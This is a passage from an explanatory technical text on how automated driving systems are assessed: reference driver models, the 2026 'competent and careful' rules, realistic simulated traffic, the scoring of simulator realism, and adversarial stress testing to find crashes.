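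IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the assumptions a safety model has to make about the foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard they may brake, how quickly they may accelerate and how fast they may move sideways. It does not fix the values, so two developers can both follow the standard and keep very different distances. An assessor can still ask both for the same list of numbers.

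### The fuzzy safety model

UNECE's second reference driver, the fuzzy safety model, predicts danger and brakes in proportion to it. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly unsafe, with a value between 0 and 1. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes the model's code.

The model first checks whether the other car is on course to enter the path of the vehicle under test. It divides the sideways distance between them by the other car's sideways speed to get the time until their paths meet. There is a risk if this time is shorter than the time the vehicle under test needs to drive completely past the other car, plus 0.1 seconds.

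Next, the model checks the distance along the road in two ways. The cautious check uses the RSS formula without the acceleration terms, once with comfortable braking of 4 metres per second squared and once with hard braking of 6. In the example, the danger value rises from 0 at a gap of about 94 metres to 1 at about 60, and the model's braking rises with it from 0 to 4 metres per second squared. The urgent check assumes that the other car holds its speed. It takes effect at a gap of about 15 metres and increases the braking to 6 metres per second squared by about 12 metres.

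The fuzzy model has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, and in a cut-in it doesn't have to wait for the other car to drift 0.375 metres. If the other car moves sideways at 1 metre per second, the fuzzy model can start braking 0.75 seconds after the movement begins, while the careful-driver model takes about 1.5 seconds.

### How the two models compare with real drivers

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both UNECE models on 38 near-crashes from American roads. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the driver behind had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements from video, radar and speed records, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have been crashes.

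The careful-driver model braked in 34 of the cases, and in 27 of those it braked later than the real driver. The median delay was half a second. The model crashed three times, each time when the other car was moving sideways quickly. People seem to react faster when a situation is more urgent, but the model always reacts 1.15 seconds after the drift.

The fuzzy model never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, and its median lead across all 38 was 0.7 seconds. In five cases it was more than two seconds early, and once it braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues note that an earlier study found the same tendency in ordinary motorway traffic, where the model often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane line.

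The human drivers avoided every crash partly because the researchers used only near-crashes. But only three of the 685 events they started with were crashes, so this probably matters little. The researchers also excluded cases where the driver steered away or where distraction had contributed. The remaining drivers were still ordinary volunteers, two-thirds of them under 35, who weren't chosen for being careful. A model of a careful driver should brake at least as early as they did. With 38 cases the exact delay is uncertain, but the careful-driver model looks too slow.

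A reference model that brakes later than a careful driver makes the test too lenient. If a careful driver brakes half a second sooner than the model, the pass line in the worked example is 12.4 metres instead of 16.5, and an ADS that crashes after a 14-metre cut-in should fail rather than pass. The fuzzy model may make the test too strict, because it can start slowing at a slight movement that a careful human would reasonably ignore, and so avoid a crash when the other car later swerves, which the human could not. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency to the models, such as the other car's sideways speed.

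The way testers describe the traffic also affects the verdict. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) simulated 362 cut-ins filmed by drones on German motorways, each at ten starting distances, from 2 seconds of travel down to 0.2. It tested four reference models, including RSS and both UNECE drivers, on the recorded movements and on simplified versions of them. In the version closest to Regulation 157, the car that cuts in holds a constant speed along the road. The simplification changed which runs counted as failures, and the size of the change depended on the model and the failure criterion. Real drivers often speed up or slow down as they change lanes, so the simplified test can make a crash unpreventable even if it was preventable with the recorded movements.

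### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, built its own reference driver and called it NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted, and who always looks at the danger. The model's response time depends on how quickly the evidence builds up that another road user is doing something unexpected, so it responds sooner in a conflict that develops fast. The careful-driver model does not account for this urgency.

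In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reported a comparison of NIEON and Waymo's ADS in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo's cars operated. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with NIEON and then with the ADS.

| | Crashes avoided | Reduction in serious-injury risk |
|---|---|---|
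| NIEON | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's ADS | 75% | 93% |

An attentive human would therefore have prevented most of these crashes, and Waymo's ADS prevented one more out of every eight. The difference in injury risk is larger, because braking earlier reduces the impact speed even when the cars still collide. NIEON left 16% of the original injury risk, and the ADS left 7%. But the set of crashes was small. Waymo's earlier study of the same area covered 72 fatal crashes, and the ADS was the responding vehicle in only some of that study's simulations.

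Waymo built the ADS, the reference driver and the simulation, so it had many chances to favour its own car. For example, a slightly slower NIEON would have made the ADS look better. Outsiders can criticise the response model because Waymo has published how it works, but they cannot run Waymo's software through the same crashes. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation on safety principles, mentions the comparison but cautions that the findings are specific to one operator. An independent test of NIEON would be stronger evidence than another comparison by Waymo. It could check NIEON's braking against that of real drivers in near-crashes, as Olleja and colleagues did with the UNECE models.

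### "Competent and careful" in the 2026 rules

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 apply the same idea to every driverless vehicle. The Department for Transport notes that they expect an automated driving system (ADS) to be no less safe than a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 157 defined this driver numerically for three motorway scenarios. The new rules cover city streets, junctions and pedestrians, for which there is no agreed model of the driver.

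UNECE's working group has drafted an explanation of the careful driver. According to the summary of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the careful driver is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, with allowance for national differences. They can use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or a combination, and no single approach is presumed to be better. Much of this wording also appears in the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal dated 31 May. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the guidance adds no obligations of its own.

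One manufacturer could therefore use a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and another a driver who takes 1.5. Their pass lines in the worked cut-in would be 13.2 and 19.5 metres, and both could describe their driver as competent and careful. The manufacturer with the slower driver has the easier test. The draft calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers, but an assessor has to notice if the manufacturer has chosen badly. To check the choice, the assessor could also ask for the results with a faster driver and count how many passes become failures.

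A behaviour-based approach avoids having to choose a reaction time. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have jointly developed a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles, based on how examiners assess learner drivers. The public seems to think about driving this way too. *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, notes that earlier consultation had found no clear definition of "careful and competent". In their workshops for the Department for Transport, people described such driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as the benchmark. But testers still need a model for emergencies, because a list of good habits cannot determine whether a car should have avoided a particular crash at 15 metres.

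### Average, careful or as good as possible

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three possible safety standards for Britain. An ADS could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some of the people they consulted thought all three standards were too low.

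The average driver is the easiest to measure, because crash statistics already include everyone, even drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. If a tenth of all driving were like this and produced half of the crashes, the other nine-tenths would have a crash rate of 56% of the average. An ADS that only matched the average would then crash 1.8 times as often as the drivers in that nine-tenths. Testers also can't use an average to pass or fail an ADS on a single test, such as a cut-in, because they would have to decide how often the driver is asleep before they could program an average reaction.

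The no-fault standard has the weakness already seen in RSS. An ADS could meet it while hitting every driver who cut in too closely.

At the other extreme, the standard could be the best technically possible response. In the worked example, a system that starts braking a tenth of a second after the drift, and otherwise brakes like the careful-driver model, needs a gap of only 7.8 metres. At gaps between 7.8 and 16.5 metres, an ADS can therefore hit a car that a faster-reacting system would have avoided, and still pass under the careful-driver standard. It is hard to see why the victim of such a crash should accept the excuse that a human would have been too slow.

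The Department for Transport still proposes the careful driver as the standard. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and that a higher standard would add to the international requirements and delay vehicles that could save lives. When an earlier government proposed a careful-driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Several opponents objected because they wanted a more ambitious standard. More recently, one respondent worried that a stricter standard would make cars overcautious and provoke other drivers into aggression.

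The argument about measurement is weak for emergency braking. The EU's cut-in formula assumes that an ADS starts to brake within 0.1 seconds, which no human can do, and a track crew can test this. The argument is much stronger for situations that depend on judgement, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out, because nobody can calculate the best possible response. Regulators could reasonably require machine-level reactions where the best response can be calculated from physics, and keep the careful human driver as the minimum standard elsewhere.

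The UNECE models and the NIEON comparison test how a car responds when someone else creates the danger, so neither covers crashes that an ADS might cause in ways no human would, for example by stopping without reason in fast traffic. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 partly deals with this by setting two aims: automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and roads should be safer with them than without them. A reference driver can help assess the first, but the second depends on the crash record of the whole fleet.

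## Building simulated drivers that react

Engineers use a reference driver model to judge whether a crash should count against an ADS. Whether a crash happens at all depends largely on the drivers around the ADS, and in a simulator engineers have to build those drivers too. The simulated drivers need to brake about as readily as people do, because a reckless ADS passes the test if they brake too readily, and a careful ADS gets hit if they never brake.

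### Replayed recordings

The simplest background vehicle replays a recording. Engineers take the positions and speeds that a test car's sensors logged on a real road, replace the test car with the ADS, and move all other road users exactly as they moved in the recording.

Suppose the test car's human driver held 25 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. In the simulator, the ADS detects debris ahead and slows to 20 metres per second over two seconds. The gap behind it shrinks by 5 metres during the braking and by another 5 metres each second afterwards, so the replayed car hits the ADS five seconds after the braking began. Almost any real driver would have slowed down in that time, so the collision is a false failure.

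A replay can also hide a real collision. Suppose the human driver in the recording pulled out of a side road and an approaching car braked to make room. If an ADS hesitates and pulls out two seconds later, the approaching car should be much closer, because its driver had no reason to brake. The replayed car still brakes at the recorded moment, which opens a gap that would not have been there.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, warn that replayed cars are much more aggressive than real drivers because they never leave their planned route. *WorldOcc* (2026) says that NAVSIM, the replay benchmark mentioned earlier, cannot test how a car responds to traffic over time. A replay is accurate only while the ADS drives much as the human did, but testers usually want to know what happens when it drives differently.

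### Rules and the Intelligent Driver Model

Popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move other vehicles by simple rules or by replay, according to a survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. The best-known rule for following another car is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. Its inputs are the driver's speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the closing speed Δv. Its output is an acceleration:

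a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, a is the strongest acceleration, and b is a comfortable rate of braking. The driver leaves a gap of s₀ when stationary and prefers to stay T seconds behind the car ahead. Together these give s*, the gap the driver wants at that moment.

Take a background car at 25 metres per second that is 60 metres behind the vehicle under test, which is travelling at 20. With v₀ = 30 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², one step of the calculation is:

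s* = 2 + 37.5 + 36.1 = 75.6 m

acceleration = 1.5 × [1 − 0.48 − (75.6 / 60)²] = −1.6 m/s²

If the simulator works in steps of a tenth of a second, then after one step the background car has slowed to 24.84 metres per second and the gap has shrunk to 59.5 metres. The simulator then repeats the calculation with the new values.

The formula works much less well for a cut-in. If the vehicle under test moves in only 20 metres ahead, it gives a braking rate of about 21 metres per second squared, roughly twice what tyres can deliver, so the simulator has to cap it. Braking at 0.6 metres per second squared would be enough to avoid a collision at these speeds, and a human driver would probably brake lightly and accept a short gap for a while. The basic IDM driver also has no reaction time and never looks away. Montali and colleagues call such drivers overly accommodating, and an ADS that forces its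 way into small gaps will look safer among them than it is.

IDM only models how a car follows the one ahead, so simulators need a second rule, such as MOBIL, for changing lanes. Rahmani and colleagues find that these rules capture important features of traffic as a whole but don't reproduce the variety of individual drivers well. Engineers can give each car a different T or v₀, but no setting produces a driver who starts to change lanes and then abandons the change.

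### Learning from recorded drivers

Engineers can instead train a neural network to copy human drivers, a method called imitation learning. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, they collect many examples of driving situations and what the driver did next, then adjust the network until its outputs match the recorded actions as closely as possible. The network receives a map and the recent movements of nearby road users, and returns a steering and speed command or a short path.

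Small errors build up when the network drives. If a simulated car drifts slightly towards the kerb, it ends up where careful human drivers rarely went, so the network has few examples of how to recover and may drift further. Engineers reduce this problem by letting the network drive in simulation during training and correcting it from whatever position it reaches.

The recordings also leave out some of the reasons for what drivers did. A car may have braked for a queue that the recording car's sensors couldn't see, and a network trained on that example can learn to stop for no reason. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, trace abnormal stops and unsafe manoeuvres in simulated traffic to this mismatch between what drivers responded to and what the sensors recorded.

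*AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) measured how much hidden road users matter. In the scenes where the recording car's view was most obstructed, a model that used only the paths of road users had a collision rate of 58%. Adding raw data from the laser scanner reduced it to 43%. The paper's own system, also called AutoWorld, uses the scanner data to predict which parts of the scene will be occupied, then moves the traffic accordingly. Its collision rate was much lower, at 15%, but still far above any rate on real roads.

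### Moving all road users together

If a separate copy of a network drives each car, the copies can produce conflicting plans. Newer systems use one network to generate the movements of everyone in the scene, usually by token prediction or diffusion.

Token prediction generates traffic the way language models generate text, one fragment at a time. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) describes the method. Engineers cut recorded paths into short pieces and group similar ones into a vocabulary, commonly of about 2,000 half-second movements. For each road user, the network gives every movement in the vocabulary a probability. The simulator picks one movement for each road user, moves them all, and feeds the new positions back into the network. Sixteen rounds produce eight seconds of traffic. The choices in a round all depend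 on the same past but are made separately, so two cars can still enter the same gap in the same half-second.

In November 2026, the Chinese company Baidu, which operates driverless taxis, described a simulator of this kind in *Apollo World*. At each step, the network takes into account the test vehicle's actions, so the traffic can respond to them. Each simulated driver has a destination, and engineers can make the drivers more cautious or more aggressive. The simulator also generates matching camera and laser-scanner data for the ADS.

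Before Baidu's simulator carries out a movement predicted by its network, it checks whether the road user would collide, leave the road or stall. If a check fails, a conventional planner controls that road user until the network's predictions pass again. This removes absurd crashes, but it may also remove realistic mistakes, such as pulling out without looking. Engineers can turn the planner off, and might want to when testing how an ADS copes with bad drivers.

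To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise to recorded movements and the model learns to recover the originals. To generate new traffic, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps until plausible movements remain. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, use this method to produce a background car's path together with its throttle, steering and brake commands. At each step, they can nudge the result towards a goal, such as a target speed, staying on the road or, when engineers are looking for failures, a collision.

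AutoWorld uses diffusion to generate a new plan for all road users together every second. If the vehicle under test brakes just after an update, the traffic keeps following the old plan for almost a second. Human drivers can also take that long to react, but their delay depends on what they notice rather than on an update schedule.

A setting on an adjustable simulated driver can also appear to work for the wrong reason. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a model with separate settings for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. In an early version, the speed setting appeared to work very well, but 76% of the road users it controlled had stopped. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed. A tester who asks for "cautious traffic" therefore needs to check how the traffic actually behaves.

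### How realism is scored

The main public measure of realism is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and a map, then generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users in each. The scoring uses the 32 versions to estimate how probable the recorded behaviour was. It doesn't require an exact match, because real drivers could have done many things from the same starting point.

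For example, if a car did not crash in the recording but crashes in one of its 32 simulated futures, the recorded outcome has a simulated probability of 31 in 32, so the car scores about 0.97 for collisions. For speed, the scorer sorts the simulated values into ranges. If a quarter of them fall in the same range as the recorded speed, the score at that moment is 0.25.

The total is a weighted average of ten such measures. Pei and colleagues give the weights for the 2025 version, which the leaderboard still uses:

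| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.25 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 |
| Distance to the nearest road user | 0.10 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 |
| Speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration | 0.05 each |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 |
| Running red lights | 0.05 |

Waymo isn't holding a formal competition in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. These published results use the 2025 scoring:

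| Simulated traffic | Score |
|---|---|
| Every road user keeps its last speed and direction | 0.399 |
| SceneDiffuser, a 2024 diffusion model | 0.703 |
| SMART, a 2024 token model | 0.781 |
| SMART-R1, Pei and colleagues' refinement of SMART | 0.786 |
| AutoWorld | 0.787 |
| The recorded future itself | 0.833 |

Even a perfect copy of the recorded future would score below 1, because the scorer pools each road user's values over the eight seconds. If a car spent equal time in four speed ranges, a perfect copy of it would score only 0.25 for speed. The best models' scores are therefore nearly 90% of the way from the crudest method's score to a perfect copy's. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for the rule-based simulator SUMO. That result uses the 2024 version of the score, so it is only roughly comparable, but learned traffic still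 seems clearly more realistic in ordinary driving.

### What a high score leaves untested

Rare behaviour has very little effect on the score. Suppose one scenario in 10,000 contains a driver who runs into the back of a queue while looking at a phone. A model that never produces such drivers loses at most 0.0001 from its average score, the same as the difference between AutoWorld and the next-best system in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' comparison.

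The recordings also contain few such drivers to learn from. The scenarios come from 103,354 stretches of 20 seconds, or about 574 hours. A human driver averaging 25 miles per hour has a reported crash about once every 20,000 hours, so a sample this short would include few crashes, even with dozens of other vehicles in view. Montali and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and note that several entrants deliberately removed collisions from their simulated futures. They point out that distracted drivers exist, and that a poor ADS should sometimes crash among realistic traffic.

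The task leaves out some dangerous situations. Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains that the simulation excludes road users who appear after the first moment, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Entrants also simulate the test car themselves, and it imitates recorded driving like the rest of the traffic, so the score doesn't show how that traffic would respond to an unfamiliar ADS.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did test this by letting separate driving software control the vehicle under test. That vehicle collided with AutoWorld's traffic at a rate of 10% when driven by rule-based software and 13% when driven by learned software. AutoWorld's own vehicles collided with one another at rates of 9% and 11%, respectively. The traffic may therefore also have been at fault in many of the test vehicle's collisions. An engineer could still use this traffic to look for faults, but would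 have to examine each crash before attributing it to the ADS.

A higher realism score can go with worse driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART with drivers trained mainly by practising against copies of themselves. SMART scored higher for realism, at 0.755 against 0.725, but had more collisions. The score can also penalise a simulated driver for avoiding a crash. In one recording, measurement noise made a human-driven car appear to hit the edge of the road, so simulated cars that stayed clear of the edge lost points. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) estimates that such cases made up about 6% of scenarios.

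### A real car in simulated traffic

Augmented-reality testing puts a real car on an empty track and surrounds it with simulated traffic. The car reports its position and speed by radio many times a second. A simulator places the car in a virtual copy of the track, moves the background vehicles in response, and sends their positions back. The ADS then treats the simulated vehicles as if its own sensors had detected them. The University of Michigan has used this method at Mcity, its test track.

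The method deals with the trigger problem described earlier for foam targets. If the ADS slows before a cut-in, a simulated driver can slow too, wait for a later gap or give up, as a person might. Collisions with simulated vehicles cause no damage, so testers can stage a crash with a lorry at full speed. The tyres, brakes and steering of the car under test are real, and so are the delays between the ADS's decision and the car's movement.

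The simulator usually sends the ADS a list of objects, bypassing the cameras and radar, so the test doesn't show whether the ADS would have detected a dark car in the rain. Testers can insert artificial objects into the sensor data instead, but the result then depends on how realistic those objects are. Communication delays also cause position errors. At 25 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second puts the car 2.5 metres from its position in the simulator, which is a large error in a close cut-in. The simulated drivers also have the same faults on the track as they do on a computer.

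### Checking a simulator against the road

Simulators differ from real roads in sensors, vehicle physics and human behaviour. Simulated camera images may lack the glare, dirt and spray that make a real pedestrian hard to see. Many traffic simulators, including those entered in Waymo's challenge, leave out sensors and represent road users as boxes with known positions.

Errors in vehicle physics are easier to measure. If a simulator assumes braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 25 metres per second stops in 39 metres. If worn tyres limit the real car to 7, it needs almost 45. An ADS that stops 5 metres short of an obstacle in the simulator would hit it on a real road.

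To show that a simulator is credible, as the EU requires, engineers can run the same braking scenario several times on a track and in the simulator, then compare when the car began to brake, how its speed fell and how small the gap became. They should set the permitted error beforehand and keep some track runs out of the tuning, because a simulator tuned to match ten runs will match those ten even if it predicts others badly. Agreement on a dry track at 15 metres per second is also weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for a wet road at 30.

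Human behaviour doesn't allow such a direct check, because nobody can put the same drivers back in the same situation and see what else they might have done. Researchers compare how often things happen instead. Wang, Xiang and colleagues did this for recorded traffic and two leading token models, SMART and CAT-K, counting every moving road user:

| | Recorded | SMART | CAT-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road users in a collision | 0.6% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
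| Scenes with a collision | 5.2% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Scenes with a road user off the road | 14.4% | 19.1% | 19.5% |
| Scenes with a traffic violation | 20.7% | 38.8% | 36.5% |

The simulated traffic had about three times as many scenes with collisions as the recordings. The true difference is probably much larger. The recordings show collisions in one nine-second scene out of twenty, far more often than real vehicles crash, so most of these "collisions" must be measurement errors, such as two cars' outlines overlapping slightly. Both models still score about 0.78 for realism on Waymo's leaderboard.

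Wang, Xiang and colleagues then added a filter that steers CAT-K away from movements likely to end badly. It reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, but the realism score in their tests fell from 0.76 to 0.72. They argue that the score rewards copying recorded behaviour even when its cause is missing. That may partly explain the drop, but the filtered cars' speeds and accelerations also matched those of real drivers less well.

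A manufacturer can therefore have good evidence that its simulated car brakes like the real one, but weak evidence that its simulated drivers behave like people. An assessor should ask for each kind of evidence separately, and the evidence about drivers should cover the behaviour that the test depends on. For a cut-in test, the manufacturer should compare how closely simulated drivers cut in, and how hard they brake afterwards, with recordings from the roads where the ADS will operate.

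## Searching for traffic behaviour that makes the car fail

Simulated drivers that behave like people rarely make a good ADS crash, because most traffic is uneventful. Engineers looking for faults therefore let a search program control one or more background vehicles. The program tries a behaviour, measures how close the vehicle under test came to a crash, and uses the result to choose the next one. Traffic chosen this way makes an adversarial scenario, and "the adversary" can mean either the program or a vehicle it controls.

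Write b for everything the background vehicles do in one run, meaning all their steering, braking and acceleration. If D(b) measures the danger in that run, the task is to

maximise D(b), subject to p(b) ≥ c

with every vehicle on the road and within its physical limits. Here p(b) is the probability of the behaviour under a model of human driving, and c is the lowest probability the engineers will accept. Without the physical limits the adversary could brake at 20 metres per second squared, and without c it could swerve at the ADS in every run.

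D(b) depends on how the ADS responds, so the program has to run the simulation to find it and can't use a formula. It can try only a tiny fraction of the possible behaviours. In a two-lane simulation in *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), a single adversary chooses one of five actions at each of up to 40 steps, which allows about 9 × 10²⁷ different sequences.

### Time to collision as a measure of danger

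The simplest D is 1 for a crash and 0 for anything else, but it gives the search no guidance until a crash happens by chance. Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) tried it on a two-lane motorway in *CRASH*. When the adversary always started behind the vehicle under test, it soon learned to speed up and hit that vehicle. When it could start in any of eight positions, learning slowed sharply. They then added a reward based on time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, and the adversary learned to cause crashes from all eight.

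Time to collision changes smoothly, so the program can use it to measure whether a change in behaviour made a run slightly more dangerous. It is an imperfect target because two situations with the same time to collision can require very different braking. A car closing at 2 metres per second on another 4 metres ahead has a time to collision of 2 seconds and needs to brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. A car closing at 20 metres per second from 40 metres away also has 2 seconds, but needs to brake ten times as hard.

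If both cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite however close they are. Suppose one car follows 3 metres behind another, both at 30 metres per second. If the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the rear car does the same half a second later, they collide 1.25 seconds after the front car starts braking. The basic formula also misses cars in other lanes. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calculates separate times along and across the road and uses the longer one, since two cars touch only when they overlap in both directions.

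The two cases have the same time to collision but differ in the braking needed to avoid a crash, v²/2d. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) used both measures to sort 300 simulated runs of a driverless lorry. Of the nine runs that ended in a collision, they classed four as unavoidable, because the lorry would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, and blamed its planning software for the other five.

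This classification is not certain. On average, the required braking passed 7 metres per second squared only 0.23 seconds before impact. Either the other vehicle entered the lorry's path at the last moment, or the lorry had time to brake and didn't. Passing the threshold doesn't show which happened, because the required braking also rises while a driver delays.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) rewards the adversary for a crash and penalises it for improbable behaviour. Researchers first used it on software that tells pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars.

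AST treats the test as a series of decisions, which mathematicians call a Markov decision process. One run goes as follows:

1. The simulator puts everyone in their starting positions.
2. The adversary picks an action for the next time step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in the car's sensor readings.
3. The simulator applies the action, the ADS responds, and everything moves forward one step.
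4. The simulator reports how probable the action was and whether there has been a crash.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there is a crash or time runs out.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from a score, then adjusts the adversary to score better in later runs. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out the scoring. In simplified form, it is:

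| Situation at this step | Score |
|---|---|
| Crash | 0 |
| Time has run out with no crash | −α − β × final distance |
| Neither | log p(action) |

The logarithm of a probability is zero for an event that is sure to happen and becomes more negative as the event becomes less likely. Adding the logarithms for each step gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so among runs that end in a crash, the most probable one scores best.

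Koren, Alsaif and colleagues used 10,000 for α and 1,000 for β. With those values, three versions of a cut-in might score as follows (the probabilities are invented):

| Background vehicle | Probability | Log | Ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cuts in, brakes gently, then holds its speed | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 | −3.0 | Misses by 1 metre: −11,000 | −11,003 |
| B: cuts in, brakes very hard, keeps braking | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0001 | −9.2 | Crash: 0 | −9.2 |
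| C: cuts in, brakes firmly, keeps braking | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 | −4.6 | Crash: 0 | −4.6 |

Near-miss A is 500 times as likely as crash B but scores far worse. Even a crash with a probability of one in a million would score −13.8, easily beating A. The penalty for improbable actions therefore helps the adversary choose C over B, but it doesn't stop the adversary from choosing B if C doesn't exist.

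Engineers can change this by reducing α. With α at 5 and β at 1, the near-miss scores −9.0, slightly higher than crash B. Warner and colleagues found a similar trade-off with the lorry. With α at 10,000, 96% of the training runs ended in a collision. With α at 500, only 45% did, but the adversary used more probable disturbances.

In the experiment by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. It used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula described earlier, that ignored anyone not yet in the road. The adversary exploited this by making pedestrians move quickly off the kerb. The probability of this behaviour came from a model in which pedestrians, on average, hold their course wherever the car is. AST finds the most likely crash under that model, so if the model is wrong, real pedestrians may cause different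 crashes.

AST also tends to find crashes that are no use to an engineer. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that it often made a pedestrian walk into a car that had already stopped, and that it kept finding the same kind of crash. Corso and colleagues changed the scoring so that a crash counted only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) beforehand. In most of the crashes AST then found, the car drove improperly in more than a quarter of the time steps. In one, errors in the car's sensor readings kept it from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. Corso and colleagues also tried a bonus for crashes that differed from earlier ones.

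By 2026 researchers had extended AST from testing simple formulas to testing commercial software. Warner and colleagues tested Torc Robotics' lorry planner in the Object Sim simulator. A car cut in front of the lorry, and the adversary altered the software's estimate of the car's position, not how the car drove. The lorry never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors, whereas IDM crashed in 40.1% of runs with random errors. With a trained AST adversary, the lorry crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs.

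AST reached 94.6% by using errors that were far less probable than those found by a second method, diffusion-based failure sampling. This method trains a diffusion model on the runs that came closest to a crash, uses it to generate new runs, and repeats. It produced a collision in only about 3% of runs, at a computing cost of 52 cents each against 2 cents for AST, but the collisions were more varied and the errors behind them were about as probable as ordinary ones. Diffusion-based sampling is therefore probably the better choice for an engineer who wants to know which crashes to worry about, while AST is better for finding a single crash quickly.

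A search that finds few crashes is weak evidence of safety. Warner and colleagues tested the same lorry while changing only the learning rate, which controls how much the adversary changes after each batch of runs, and the share of runs with a collision fell from 96% to 3%. A manufacturer who reports such a result should also show that the same search finds faults planted on purpose.

### Changing a path by gradient

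If a program can calculate how a tiny change in each input would affect the outcome, it doesn't have to search by trial and error. It can start from a recorded path, work out which small changes in steering and acceleration would bring two cars closer together, make those changes, and repeat. The set of best small changes is called the gradient.

STRIVE and KING, both from 2022, are well-known examples. KING calculates the gradient through a simple model of how vehicles move. STRIVE changes the inputs to a learned traffic model, so that the new path still resembles recorded driving. STRIVE then looks for a way the vehicle under test could have avoided the crash, and discards the scenario if it finds none. Usually neither method can calculate a gradient through the ADS itself, so both rely on a stand-in for the ADS or a prediction of what the ADS will do.

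Li, Lan and colleagues compared STRIVE with newer methods, including their own RiskFlow, on 100 recorded scenes. RiskFlow generates movements for all cars with a learned model, then uses 30 gradient steps to push selected cars towards others while penalising them for leaving the road. With two controlled cars, STRIVE scored 0.62 for realism and RiskFlow scored 0.92. With ten, STRIVE's score fell to 0.14 and RiskFlow's to 0.58, but STRIVE caused the most collisions in both cases. RiskFlow took 49 seconds per scene, compared with 18 minutes for the slowest method.

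However, the study counted collisions between any two cars, whether or not an ADS was involved. With five controlled cars, 46% of RiskFlow's scenes contained a collision, compared with 49% when Li, Lan and colleagues switched off the gradient steps. Most of these crashes therefore probably came from the kind of simulated traffic errors described in the previous section, and the search added little.

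### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

A path chosen in advance can miss if the ADS does something unexpected. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can react, for example by following the ADS into another lane.

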